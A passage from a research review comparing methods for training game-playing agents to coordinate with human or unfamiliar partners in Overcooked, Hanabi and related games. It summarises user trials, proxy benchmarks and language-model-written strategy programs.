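Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, who played one-minute games with nine different agents in random order. They used two kitchens, *Counter Circuit* and a harder one of their own called *Multi-strategy Counter*, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. Besides fictitious co-play, the comparison included two other ways of building a pool. Maximum entropy population, or MEP, rewards the partners in the pool for behaving differently from one another.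 CoMeDi trains partners that score badly with each other, so that their conventions clash, and adds a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. The average scores were:

| Source of practice partners | *Counter Circuit*, used directly | *Counter Circuit*, with GAMMA | *Multi-strategy Counter*, used directly | *Multi-strategy Counter*, with GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
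| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP pool and human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA raised the average score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, though its improvement over MEP in *Counter Circuit* could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). The version trained on both kinds of data did best in both kitchens. In the harder kitchen, however, people scored 93 points with it and 85 with an agent trained only on human games, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.43). That agent was trained with Carroll and colleagues' 2019 method on no more than a few dozen recorded games.

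These results also reverse the 2021 ranking. Training against an imitation of human play now beat fictitious co-play by 54 to 26 in *Counter Circuit* and by 85 to 34 in *Multi-strategy Counter*, and it had also won in an earlier round of the same study. Liang and colleagues built their fictitious co-play pool from eight agents instead of 32, but this probably explains only part of the gap. When Strouse and colleagues tried a pool of eight in simulation, deliveries fell just from 10.6 to 9.1. The two teams also used different learning algorithms, network designs and human recordings, and one team's version of a method may do much better or worse than another's.

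Details within a method can matter as much. In the earlier round, Liang and colleagues adjusted their whole network to human play instead of only the second half. This raised the score in *Counter Circuit* from 83 to 92, but lowered it from 104 to 34 in the harder kitchen, where they had fewer human games. In later simulations, limiting how far the network could move from its original state largely solved the problem.

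CoMeDi's results show how much a ranking can depend on the kitchen. In the user study reported in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), people scored higher with a CoMeDi agent than with an expert human partner, with whom they averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045). But CoMeDi came last in the *Multi-strategy Counter* kitchen. Its safeguard discourages a pool containing both onion cooks and tomato cooks, because together they can leave a pot that neither can use. The partners in CoMeDi's pool never learned to use tomatoes, and GAMMA couldn't correct this because it learned from their games.

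### Partners chosen to be difficult

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent spends much of its practice with partners it can already handle. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, let a second program, the adversary, choose *z* instead. They call the method GOAT. An adversary that simply tried to lower the score would choose useless partners, and one that they trained in this way did find a partner that stood still in a corner. GOAT's adversary maximises what they call regret:

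J(μ_z, μ_z) − J(π, μ_z)

This is how much better the partner does with a copy of itself than with the agent. Suppose the adversary can choose among three partners:

| Partner | Score with its own copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Cooks much as the agent does | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Walks round the kitchen the other way | 100 | 40 | 60 |

An adversary that maximises regret picks the partner who walks the other way, a capable cook whose convention the agent hasn't mastered. One that minimised the agent's score would instead pick the partner in the corner, from whom the agent can learn nothing. Once the agent learns to work with the capable cook, that partner's regret falls and the adversary picks another. The network that generates the partners stays fixed, so the adversary can search among the styles the network has learned but can't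 train a partner to sabotage the agent.

In the live trial, 40 people recruited through Prolific each played one game with each of six agents, in the same two kitchens that Liang and colleagues had used. The agents were GOAT, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi, an agent trained on human games, and GAMMA with an MEP pool. In *Multi-strategy Counter*, people scored 38 per cent more with GOAT than with GAMMA. In *Counter Circuit*, scores with GOAT did not differ significantly from those with GAMMA or MEP. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. That may be right, but in the earlier trial the version of GAMMA that also used human games averaged ten points more in that kitchen than the version they tested.

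The study's significance tests should be treated with some caution. It reports a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸⁰ for GOAT's lead over CoMeDi in the harder kitchen. With 40 players, an ordinary test could give that value only if the two averages differed by hundreds of standard deviations. The calculation probably treated many measurements from the same game as if they came from different people. One of Liang and colleagues' p-values is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and may have the same problem. This error would leave the averages unchanged but make the differences look more certain than they are. The best estimate of GOAT's advantage in that kitchen is therefore still 38 per cent, but a trial of this size can't measure it very precisely.

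### Training in many kitchens

All of these agents trained in the kitchens where they later played with people. In 2025, Kunal Jha and others followed a suggestion by Carroll and colleagues and trained one agent by self-play across a huge number of computer-generated kitchens, a method they called cross-environment cooperation (CEC). A habit such as "always use the top pot" is little use to an agent that is in a different kitchen every time. Jha and colleagues found that the agent could work with people even though it had practised only with itself.

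But variety in kitchens doesn't remove every arbitrary habit. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several CEC agents separately and compared their behaviour in the same situations. With an onion in hand at the bottom left of *Coordination Ring*, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, called CECP, combines varied kitchens with fictitious co-play. For a kitchen *m* and partner μ, the two methods maximise:

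- CEC: E[ J(π, π; m) ], with *m* drawn from the generated kitchens;
- CECP: E[ J(π, μ; m) ], with *m* drawn in the same way and μ from a pool of agents that had also trained in many kitchens.

Jha and others had tried a similar combination without success. Zhang and colleagues succeeded by also training the agent to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. They found that a simple classifier could predict the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and that the agent used this information. In one *Coordination Ring* situation, one pot needs one more onion and another, closer to the agent, needs two. The agent tended to use the closer pot when its partner was skilled, leaving the partner to add the last onion to the other. With a beginner, it was more likely to walk to the farther pot and finish that soup itself.

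For the live trial, Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people through Prolific and assigned each to one of two kitchens, *Coordination Ring* or *Counter Circuit*. Each person played one 200-step game, half the standard length, with each of six agents: CECP, CEC, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. On average over the two kitchens, people scored significantly higher with CECP than with any other agent. They also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. This result is more impressive than the ranking suggests, because CECP and CEC had not trained in either kitchen, while the other four agents had.

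The trial used only two of the five original kitchens, so it provides less evidence about how people and agents cope with a kitchen that is new to both. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations of the methods in 100 additional generated kitchens. CECP again did better than CEC, and the methods trained in a single kitchen failed, but all the partners were programs.

### When the partner is out of sight

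Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied what happens when neither cook can see the whole kitchen. Their method, PIP, adds two things to GAMMA, the first of which improves the invented partners. Different styles look alike from one cook's view, because the moments that distinguish them often happen outside it. They therefore train one network on both cooks' views combined, then train a second network, which has only one view, to assign styles similar to the first network's.

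The second addition is a running estimate of where the partner is and what they will do next. During training, the researchers correct this estimate using the partner's true position and later moves, but during play the agent has only its own view. In one kitchen, with simulated partners, GAMMA averaged 163 points. Either addition alone raised this to just over 180, and the two together raised it to 249.

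The live trial used Burrito, a more elaborate cooking game in which players also grill meat, wash plates and put out fires. People and agents each saw only a small area around their own character. The 66 volunteers played one two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which:

| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 476 | 370 | 356 |
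| People who ranked it first | 48 | 8 | 10 |
| Rating for coordination, out of 7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

PIP led GOAT by 29 per cent and GAMMA by 34 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the players ranked it first. But Yang, Jeong and colleagues had to retrain GOAT and GAMMA for a restricted view that neither was designed for, so the trial is weak evidence of how the three would compare in ordinary Overcooked. They also tested PIP in a restricted-view version of *Counter Circuit*, where it again came first, but only with simulated partners.

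GOAT's advantage over GAMMA almost disappeared in this trial. It was 38 per cent with people in *Multi-strategy Counter* but only 4 per cent in Burrito, where slightly more people ranked GAMMA first. In the restricted version of *Counter Circuit*, GAMMA outscored GOAT 350 to 326. A method that finds an agent's weaknesses in one kitchen may not have the same advantage in another, or may need tuning that a rival research team has less reason to do.

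### Which methods have met

This table shows which of the main methods each trial tested with people:

| Method | Carroll and colleagues | Strouse and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Chaudhary and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Yang, Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | yes | yes | | | | |
| Imitation of human play | yes | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Fictitious co-play | | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
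| MEP | | | yes | yes | yes | |
| CoMeDi | | | yes | yes | yes | |
| GAMMA | | | yes | yes | | yes |
| GAMMA with human games | | | yes | | | |
| GOAT | | | | yes | | yes |
| CEC | | | | | yes | |
| CECP | | | | | yes | |
| PIP | | | | | | yes |

GAMMA with human games, GOAT, CECP and PIP each came first in the trial that introduced it. Of the six possible pairings, only GOAT and PIP have been compared directly, in Burrito. CECP has not been compared with any form of GAMMA or any agent trained on human games, even though Yancheng Liang and Natasha Jaques co-wrote the GAMMA, GOAT and CECP studies. Scores from different trials aren't comparable, because the games differed in length and each team trained its own versions of the older methods.

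In all six trials, the researchers' own method did best. This can happen without anyone treating the other methods unfairly, because researchers tune their own method until it works and rarely publish a trial that it lost. Fictitious co-play ranked first in 2021 but near the bottom three years later, so it seems wise to wait for an independent trial before treating any of the newer methods as the best.

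Rankings within a single trial are more trustworthy. Most trials paired each person with several agents in random order, so differences in players' skill and improvement with practice should largely cancel out. The rankings are good evidence of which agent will score more in a minute or two with a stranger recruited online, who is often a beginner. About half of Liang and colleagues' players described themselves as novices at Overcooked.

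The ranking of agents could change over a longer partnership. Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose from game to game, and Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to stay out of a self-play agent's way. Carroll and colleagues' players spent about five minutes with the same agent, and no one in these trials played longer with one agent. Over several hours, people may learn to predict a rigid agent, such as one that always walks clockwise, and adaptable agents might lose some of their lead. Adaptable agents might also extend their lead if they kept learning about one person, but the trials were too short to find out.

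The players also couldn't talk to each other. In most of these kitchens, they could have agreed in one sentence at the start who fetches the onions and which way to walk, and much of the benefit of these methods comes from making up for the lack of such an agreement. It is unclear how much of their advantage would remain if people could tell the agent their plans.

The participants also never played with an agent that was new to the task itself. CECP can play in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the recipe and the scoring are the ones it trained on, and Yang, Jeong and colleagues trained every agent from scratch for each game and each kitchen. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method needs a known and fixed scoring rule, and may produce poor partners if people have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* suggests a partial remedy, which is to include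 partners in the training pool that prefer tomatoes even when onions score more, but someone still has to think of the preference before training begins.

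## Whether success in Hanabi with AI partners carries over to human play

Overcooked agents have played with people, though only for a minute or two. Hanabi researchers mostly compare methods by inter-seed cross-play, the score that separately trained agents get with one another. Misunderstandings can also be harder to notice in Hanabi. A person can see an Overcooked agent coming and step aside, but a Hanabi player who misreads a hint may not find out until the team loses a life. Conventions that agents share are therefore of little use to a human player unless the human also understands them.

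### Keeping an agent close to human play

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested two agents with live players. One had practised with an imitation of human players, as Carroll and colleagues' agent had in Overcooked. The researchers thought that the imitation was a poor model of strong players and responded arbitrarily to unfamiliar conventions, so the agent might learn tricks that worked on the imitation but confused people. The agent averaged 23.2 points with the imitation, while the imitation scored only 19.7 with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues suspected that the agent was exploiting the imitation's quirks.

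Their own agent, piKL3, stays close to recorded human play at every stage. They began with about 240,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena, where players of all levels averaged 15.9 points, and trained an imitation π_human on them. They then added search, which simulates many continuations of each legal move to estimate its expected final score Q. The probability of choosing move *a* after history *h* is

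P(a | h) ∝ π_human(a | h) · exp( Q(a | h) / λ )

A large λ keeps the player close to human habits, and a small one favours whatever scores best. Suppose people make one move 80 per cent of the time and a second move 20 per cent of the time, but the second is worth a point more. The rule picks the second move 22 per cent of the time with λ at 10, and 40 per cent of the time with λ at 1.

By varying λ, the researchers produced simulated players of different strengths who still played roughly like people. They trained piKL3 to partner these players, with less pressure to follow human habits itself. In live games, piKL3 also searches ahead before each move, mainly to avoid serious mistakes in positions unlike those in training.

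For the main trial, they recruited 56 testers through Reddit, game forums and social media. Each tester played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Random usernames and artificial delays hid which partner was which, and nobody could chat. The average scores were:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the imitation-trained agent | With piKL3 |
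|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The total includes two newcomers. Hu and colleagues conclude that both agents outperformed the human experts overall. They may be right, but each overall average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so a lead of 2.6 points could be due to chance.

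The rows for beginners and experts are more informative. Experts did better with one another than with either agent, but with beginners they did worse than either agent did. Hu and colleagues suggest that serious players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which makes them predictable to anyone who knows the same ones. Few of these players use Board Game Arena, so the agents had rarely encountered such play. But the conventions don't help with a beginner who doesn't know them. Playing well with people in Hanabi therefore involves at least two skills, playing with experts and playing with beginners, and an agent can be good at one and poor at the other.

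In a second trial, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and earned 60 cents a point. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and had perfect games 32 per cent of the time, compared with 21.2 points and 23 per cent with the imitation-trained agent. Neither difference reaches the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Both averages are well above what experts scored with the same agents in the first trial. The experts in the second trial knew which agent they had and could learn its habits, though they may also have been stronger players.

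### Programs that stand in for expert players

Because trials like these are expensive and hard to repeat, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human proxies that any research team could test an agent with. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the enthusiast site hanab.live. All the players followed the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that the community publishes online. Under these conventions, players normally discard their oldest card that no hint has touched. A hint that touches this card may mean "keep it", while other hints usually mean "play the card I am drawing attention to".

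Imitation alone produced fragile players. In three-player games, teams of imitators lost all their lives 71 per cent of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore let the imitators practise by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. The proxies learned by minimising

(1 − λ) · L_self-play + λ · D(π_imitation ‖ π_proxy)

where L_self-play falls as the team's score rises, and D measures how far the proxy's choices differ from the imitation's. With λ between 0.1 and 0.3, the three-player teams lost all their lives in only about 0.3 per cent of games. The penalty proved essential. In a separate two-player experiment, an imitator that practised without it still played well with its own copy, but the share of human moves it predicted correctly fell from 67 to 33 per cent. Self-play had replaced about half of what it knew about people.

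The finished two-player proxies predicted 63 per cent of human moves in games held out from training, and the three-player ones about 44 per cent, both somewhat worse than the imitators they came from. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information on the cards they played. Dizdarević and colleagues also checked one game between proxies move by move and found that 88 per cent of the moves followed the conventions. Three of the eight mistakes were failures to play the same blue 3.

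The researchers released 3,079 of the games for others to train on, kept the rest private, and put the proxies on a server. Each team registers in advance and receives a key for a single evaluation of 1,000 games, and the result goes on a public leaderboard. Teams therefore cannot train agents against the proxies and have only a small sample of human play to learn from. In an optional test, agents predict human moves.

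In the two-player game, the proxies averaged 22.8 with one another. The best of the first entries was off-belief learning, which scored 21.0 without any human data. An agent trained with a model that imitated the released games scored 19.4, while one trained with a model that imitated the full collection scored 22.6. Fictitious co-play, which had done well with people in its original Overcooked trial, scored 14.0. Other-Play averaged 13.9 but had a median of 19, so many of its games went well while others went very badly. DeepSeek-R1, a language model prompted to choose each move, averaged 5.4 over 100 games, and 9.9 when the prompt also described the conventions.

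A proxy can show whether an agent's hints make sense to a player who follows the H-group conventions, and every team can be tested with the same partner over a thousand games. But it represents a narrow group of people. The two-player games it is based on averaged 23.1 points, seven more than those on Board Game Arena, so it is closer to the 14 experts in the 2022 trial than to the other 42 testers. The lowest score in the collection is 1, which suggests that it contains no games in which the players lost all their lives. A proxy can react to surprises within a game, but it doesn't get to know a partner over several games or give up on one whose hints seem to make no sense. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real validation would be to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

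### Agents that agree only with one another

A study from November 2026 shows how little agreement among agents can mean. Chirra and colleagues paired a range of two-player agents with the proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program developed by the Hanabi community. They set the bot to follow the first level of the H-group conventions. The average scores were:

| Agent | Inter-seed cross-play | With the human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
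|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with high entropy | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.3 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra, rules only | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| Code by GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
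| Code by Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on Astra's code | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| Hybrid based on Fable's code | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

For comparison, the proxies scored 23.8 in self-play and the bot 21.1. (The scores with the proxies differ a little from those on the leaderboard, so they are comparable only within this table.)

The agent with the highest score in the first column has the lowest score in the second. Its method comes from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, who illustrate it with a small game in which both players receive the number shown:

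| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary self-play settles on A or B, so agents from separate runs clash half the time and average 0. The method adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. If the bonus is large, both players choose almost at random during training. Against a random partner, A and B each earn a third of a point on average and C earns a full point, so C becomes slightly more likely than A or B in every run. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by making each agent always take its most likely action. Every agent then picks C and earns 1 with any other agent.

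Forkel and colleagues prove that, for policies stored as a simple table of probabilities, a large enough entropy bonus leads every training run to the same policy, wherever it starts. They also show that this policy can be very poor. In Hanabi it is excellent, and adding the bonus raised inter-seed cross-play from 15.6 to 24.4, but it did not improve the score with the human proxies. The method makes all the runs choose the same conventions, but it uses no information about how people play, and the conventions it produces are not the ones people use.

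Similarly, level 6 off-belief learning has slightly better inter-seed cross-play than level 4 but scores almost five points lower with the proxies. The two versions used different learning algorithms, so the extra levels of reasoning may not explain the lower score. In games with three to five players, agents trained by ordinary self-play score about 24 in inter-seed cross-play but only 7 to 12 with the bot.

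A good score with one human-like partner doesn't guarantee a good score with another. Level 4 of off-belief learning scores 19.7 with the proxies and 5.2 with the bot, although both partners are supposed to follow H-group conventions. This may be because the proxies learned to recover from a partner's odd moves during billions of steps of self-play, while the bot interprets every hint strictly according to those conventions. Real players may fall anywhere between the two.

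Chirra and colleagues describe high inter-seed cross-play as necessary for coordinating with strangers. That is reasonable for a first game with someone whose habits are fixed, but less clearly true when the partner adapts, since a patient person could learn the habits of two agents that can't work with each other. A high cross-play score is also very weak evidence that an agent will suit people.

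### Conventions in writing

The remaining rows of the table come from a different kind of training. Chirra and colleagues gave each language model the rules of a game, a template and a simulator, and allowed it up to two hours to write a program that plays the game. The model could run two copies of the program together, look at the score and revise the code, but it had no internet access and couldn't read the simulator's source. Its instructions were to write a program that would work with programs from other runs, and to avoid private conventions. Each model did this six times, starting afresh with differently worded instructions. The finished programs played without further help from the model.

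These programs were weaker than the best trained networks at playing Hanabi with their own kind. But when the four strongest models were given only the rules, their programs scored between 7 and 15 with the bot, while no network trained without the conventions reached 6. When Claude Fable 5.1 was given the first-level conventions in writing, its programs averaged 20.3 with the bot, close to what the bot scores with a copy of itself. The programs could also carry out the finesse, in which a hint to one player signals another to play a card first. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32 per cent of the available finesses with the conventions and none without them.

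Playing with the bot is partly a test of whether two programs can follow the same document, because the bot follows the conventions that the models received. The proxies are a more independent check because they learned from human play. With them, the document raised the scores of two of the four strongest models by about a point and lowered those of the other two by about a point. People on hanab.live mix strategies from the wider H-group set according to their skill, and a first-level guide covers only some of these strategies. The document also lowered scores when the model was too weak to apply it. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.8 with their own copies when the model had only the rules, and 1.5 when it also had the conventions.

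The hybrids combine written conventions with long practice. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play with high entropy, but added a penalty whenever it gave a low probability to the move a coded program would have made:

−0.2 · log π(a_code | h)

Here a_code is the program's move after history *h*. The network can still choose a different move when it clearly scores better. The two hybrids averaged 21.8 and 21.0 with the proxies and about 22 with the bot, the best results with either partner. The bot scored slightly higher with them than with a copy of itself.

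The hybrid result is the best evidence that shared written knowledge helps, because the same learning method scored 11.6 and 4.4 without the program. Separate runs learned nearly the same conventions as each other with or without the program, but the program changed which conventions they learned.

### Overcooked V2 and Yokai

Chirra and colleagues also tried two games that had defeated earlier methods. In Overcooked V2, cooks see only part of the kitchen, and often only one of them knows which recipe the customer wants. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. The average scores in the six kitchens were:

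| Kitchen | Self-play, with own copy | Self-play, separate runs | Best earlier method, separate runs | Claude Fable 5.1, separate runs | GPT-6 Astra, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demo Cook Simple* | 172 | 36 | 112 | 196 | 191 |
| *Demo Cook Wide* | 195 | 40 | 62 | 203 | 211 |
| *Grounded Coordination Simple* | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 137 |
| *Grounded Coordination Ring* | 164 | −12 | 83 | 130 | 150 |
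| *Test-time Simple* | 145 | −81 | 7 | 172 | 155 |
| *Test-time Wide* | 194 | −30 | 23 | 218 | 177 |

Programs written by different models also worked well together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. GAMMA, an earlier method that people had done well with in ordinary Overcooked, scored no more than 17 here when paired across separate runs. But it scored at most 24 even with a copy of itself, which suggests it had barely learned to cook, so its low score across runs is weak evidence about its ability to coordinate.

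The two test-time kitchens are the most interesting, because the cook who knows the recipe must invent a signal and the other must work out what it means. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the informed cook leaves markers on a counter and watches which ingredient goes into the pot. It reuses signals that worked and tries another if nothing happens. The other cook treats a change of signal after cooking has started as a correction. One of Claude Fable 5.1's programs considers 17 explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates them after deliveries. Programs like these don't need to share a convention in advance if they have time to build one. That could help with people too, if they notice and answer the signals.

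Yokai is a memory game about grouping face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards, moves one and then deals with a hint. Players may end the game when they think every colour is together. The table gives inter-seed scores:

| Version | Best earlier method | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
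| 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Pairs of people averaged 5.7 points in 25 games of the nine-card version with imperfect memory. The programs scored higher when playing with one another, but neither score measures how well a person and a program would play together.

### Memory, instructions and the failures of older models

A language model's training data may include descriptions of these games, so Chirra and colleagues asked four models to name the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, explain the difficulty in each and draw its layout. Both Claude models named all six kitchens, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra named none, and no model drew a kitchen exactly. GPT-6 Astra's programs still beat every earlier method in all six. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. Programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 64 to 69 points in the first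 and 73 to 77 in the second, compared with 31 and 36 for separate runs of ordinary self-play.

A model may use knowledge that it can't recite, so the questions alone can't rule out that the programs simply reproduced remembered solutions. The questions and the new kitchens together make that unlikely.

In Hanabi, the models clearly know the human conventions. They scored 83 to 89 per cent when asked to define them, though only 42 to 75 per cent on worked examples. This knowledge probably explains some of their success with the bot when they were given only the rules. It makes a comparison of learning methods unfair to the trained networks, which lack it, but it is useful for playing with people, who share a good deal of knowledge even when they meet as strangers.

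These results seem to contradict those of Hayler and colleagues, who found that language models failed at much simpler games. But Hayler and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as GPT-5.2, and their code-writing agents had to write a program in one attempt. When Chirra and colleagues tested newer models, refined programs did better than those written in one attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons. Even without refinement, GPT-6 Astra's programs beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten environments, so better models account for much of the difference.

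The models' instructions may also matter. Chirra and colleagues warned their agents against private conventions, a remedy close to the one Hayler and colleagues proposed. When Chirra's team instead told the models to maximise their self-play scores, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and inter-seed scores. A stronger model is better at finding both policies that rely on private conventions and policies that are compatible with other partners, so developers can't assume it will produce a compatible policy unless they ask for one.

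Part of the contradiction remains. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote good programs for Overcooked V2, yet it did worse than GPT-5.2 in the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can signal with a light or give up some reward to remove a barrier. That game ends after a single signal, so a player who guesses the wrong code can't try again, whereas partners in Overcooked V2 have hundreds of steps to notice a misunderstanding. Chirra and colleagues didn't run their agents on any of the nine small games, so it is unclear how well the agents would do with no time to adapt.

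Hayler and colleagues also found one case where language models resembled people, a game in which one player hints at a card and the other guesses which one. Models that chose their moves directly scored about as well as people and used the same strategies. Models that wrote code to play the game did poorly because the code relied on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order. The programs a model writes may not reflect its knowledge of how people communicate.

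### The missing trial with people

No live person played with the coding agents or the hybrids, and Chirra and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real-world settings. The 2022 trial suggests that the results are most likely to hold for players who know the H-group conventions. A hybrid that scores about 22 with both the proxies and the bot may well suit these players, and could come close to the 23.1 that experts scored with one another.

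There is much less reason to expect this with beginners. The human experts in that trial were presumably at least as skilled in their conventions as any program, yet they averaged 9.1 with beginners, while agents trained on the games of ordinary players averaged more than 14. A hybrid might repeat the experts' mistake of playing as if its partner had read the same guide. A trial with players of every level, like the one Hu and colleagues ran, would show whether it does. Including the high-entropy agent in the same trial would also test directly whether inter-seed cross-play predicts how well an agent plays with people, since that agent has the best inter-seed score but did worse with the human proxies than any other trained network in the study.

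## Whether a shared score measures teamwork

A Hanabi trial with players of every level would probably report its main result as an average score, as the live trials in Overcooked did. The score seems a natural measure of success in a common-payoff game, where the rules give both players a single shared goal, but it is an imperfect measure of coordination. A pair can score badly for reasons unrelated to coordination, or score well while one partner ignores the other. People may also dislike the partner who earns them the most points.

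### Low scores in the Button Game

Researchers often treat the gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a measure of how badly agents coordinate with strangers. Gessler and colleagues point out that the gap can have several causes. Some agents may be poor players because their training went badly. Others may have incompatible conventions. Others may have a good plan but go wrong in situations that never came up in training, such as finding a plate on an unusual counter.

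Their Button Game shows how unfamiliar situations can produce a gap without any clash of conventions. As in the cat-and-dog game, Alice sees a pet and Bob must guess which animal it is. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button controls two light bulbs, one for each animal. If *a* is the number of the button, counting from 0, and *b* is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, she lights bulb number 2*a* + *b*. With three buttons, the bulbs are:

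| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Button 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Button 2 | 4 | 5 |

An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog, so Bob can be right every time without knowing anything about Alice's habits, unlike in the cat-and-dog game.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents by self-play. Each pair succeeded together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. An Alice who has settled on button 0 shows her Bob only bulbs 0 and 1. If he then meets an Alice who prefers button 2, he sees a bulb he never learned to read and can only guess. Another Bob, trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, learned to read every bulb and made no mistakes with any of the other Alices.

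The ten pairs needed only more varied practice, but a researcher looking at the scores alone would think they needed a common convention. The reason an agent fails may not matter to a user, but a researcher who misdiagnoses it will work on the wrong remedy.

### Starting from other agents' kitchens

To find out how much of the gap in Overcooked had the same cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the five original kitchens in two ways. One was ordinary self-play. In the other, they paired all the agents with one another, saved every tenth state of those games, and had each agent practise with itself from randomly chosen saved states. They repeated this cycle ten times. An agent might start with onions on counters it never used, but it never trained with another agent, and its total amount of practice was the same as under ordinary self-play. The average scores were:

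| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cramped Room* | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| *Asymmetric Advantages* | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| *Coordination Ring* | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| *Forced Coordination* | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| *Counter Circuit* | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

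Training from varied starts almost eliminated the gap in *Forced Coordination* and more than halved it in *Counter Circuit*. Some pairs had failed completely after ordinary training, but none did after this training. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the difficulty in Overcooked comes from coping with unfamiliar states, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

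That conclusion is too strong for *Coordination Ring*, where a gap of 71 points remained. The gap understates the improvement, because scores rose in both self-play and cross-play. Some agents discovered a faster routine worth about 300 points, and the cross-play score doubled, rising from 45 to 74 per cent of the self-play score. Pairing a fast agent with a slower one could also account for some of the remaining gap. But two cooks in this kitchen can circulate in either direction, and an agent can't learn from unusual states which way a stranger will go. It can only learn to recover when they meet head on. Across the three kitchens with a substantial gap, varied starts removed 160 of the 283 points between self-play and cross-play scores, a little over half.

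The procedure is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for training agents to play with unfamiliar partners. The saved states came from games among all ten agents, so separate developers could collect them only by exchanging agents, which zero-shot coordination rules out. Training from the same states may also have made the agents play more alike, which would narrow the gap for a different reason.

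*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the failure to conventions. In one of its games, four agents start in the centre of a small grid and must each reach a different destination. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the destinations. Agents trained by self-play averaged 990 points with copies of themselves but only 77 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs, even though every agent could see the whole grid. The researchers then trained a set of partners that lost points for entering particular states, which forced them to find other ways of doing the task. An agent that trained with these partners, without being told what they were avoiding, averaged 957 in cross-play.

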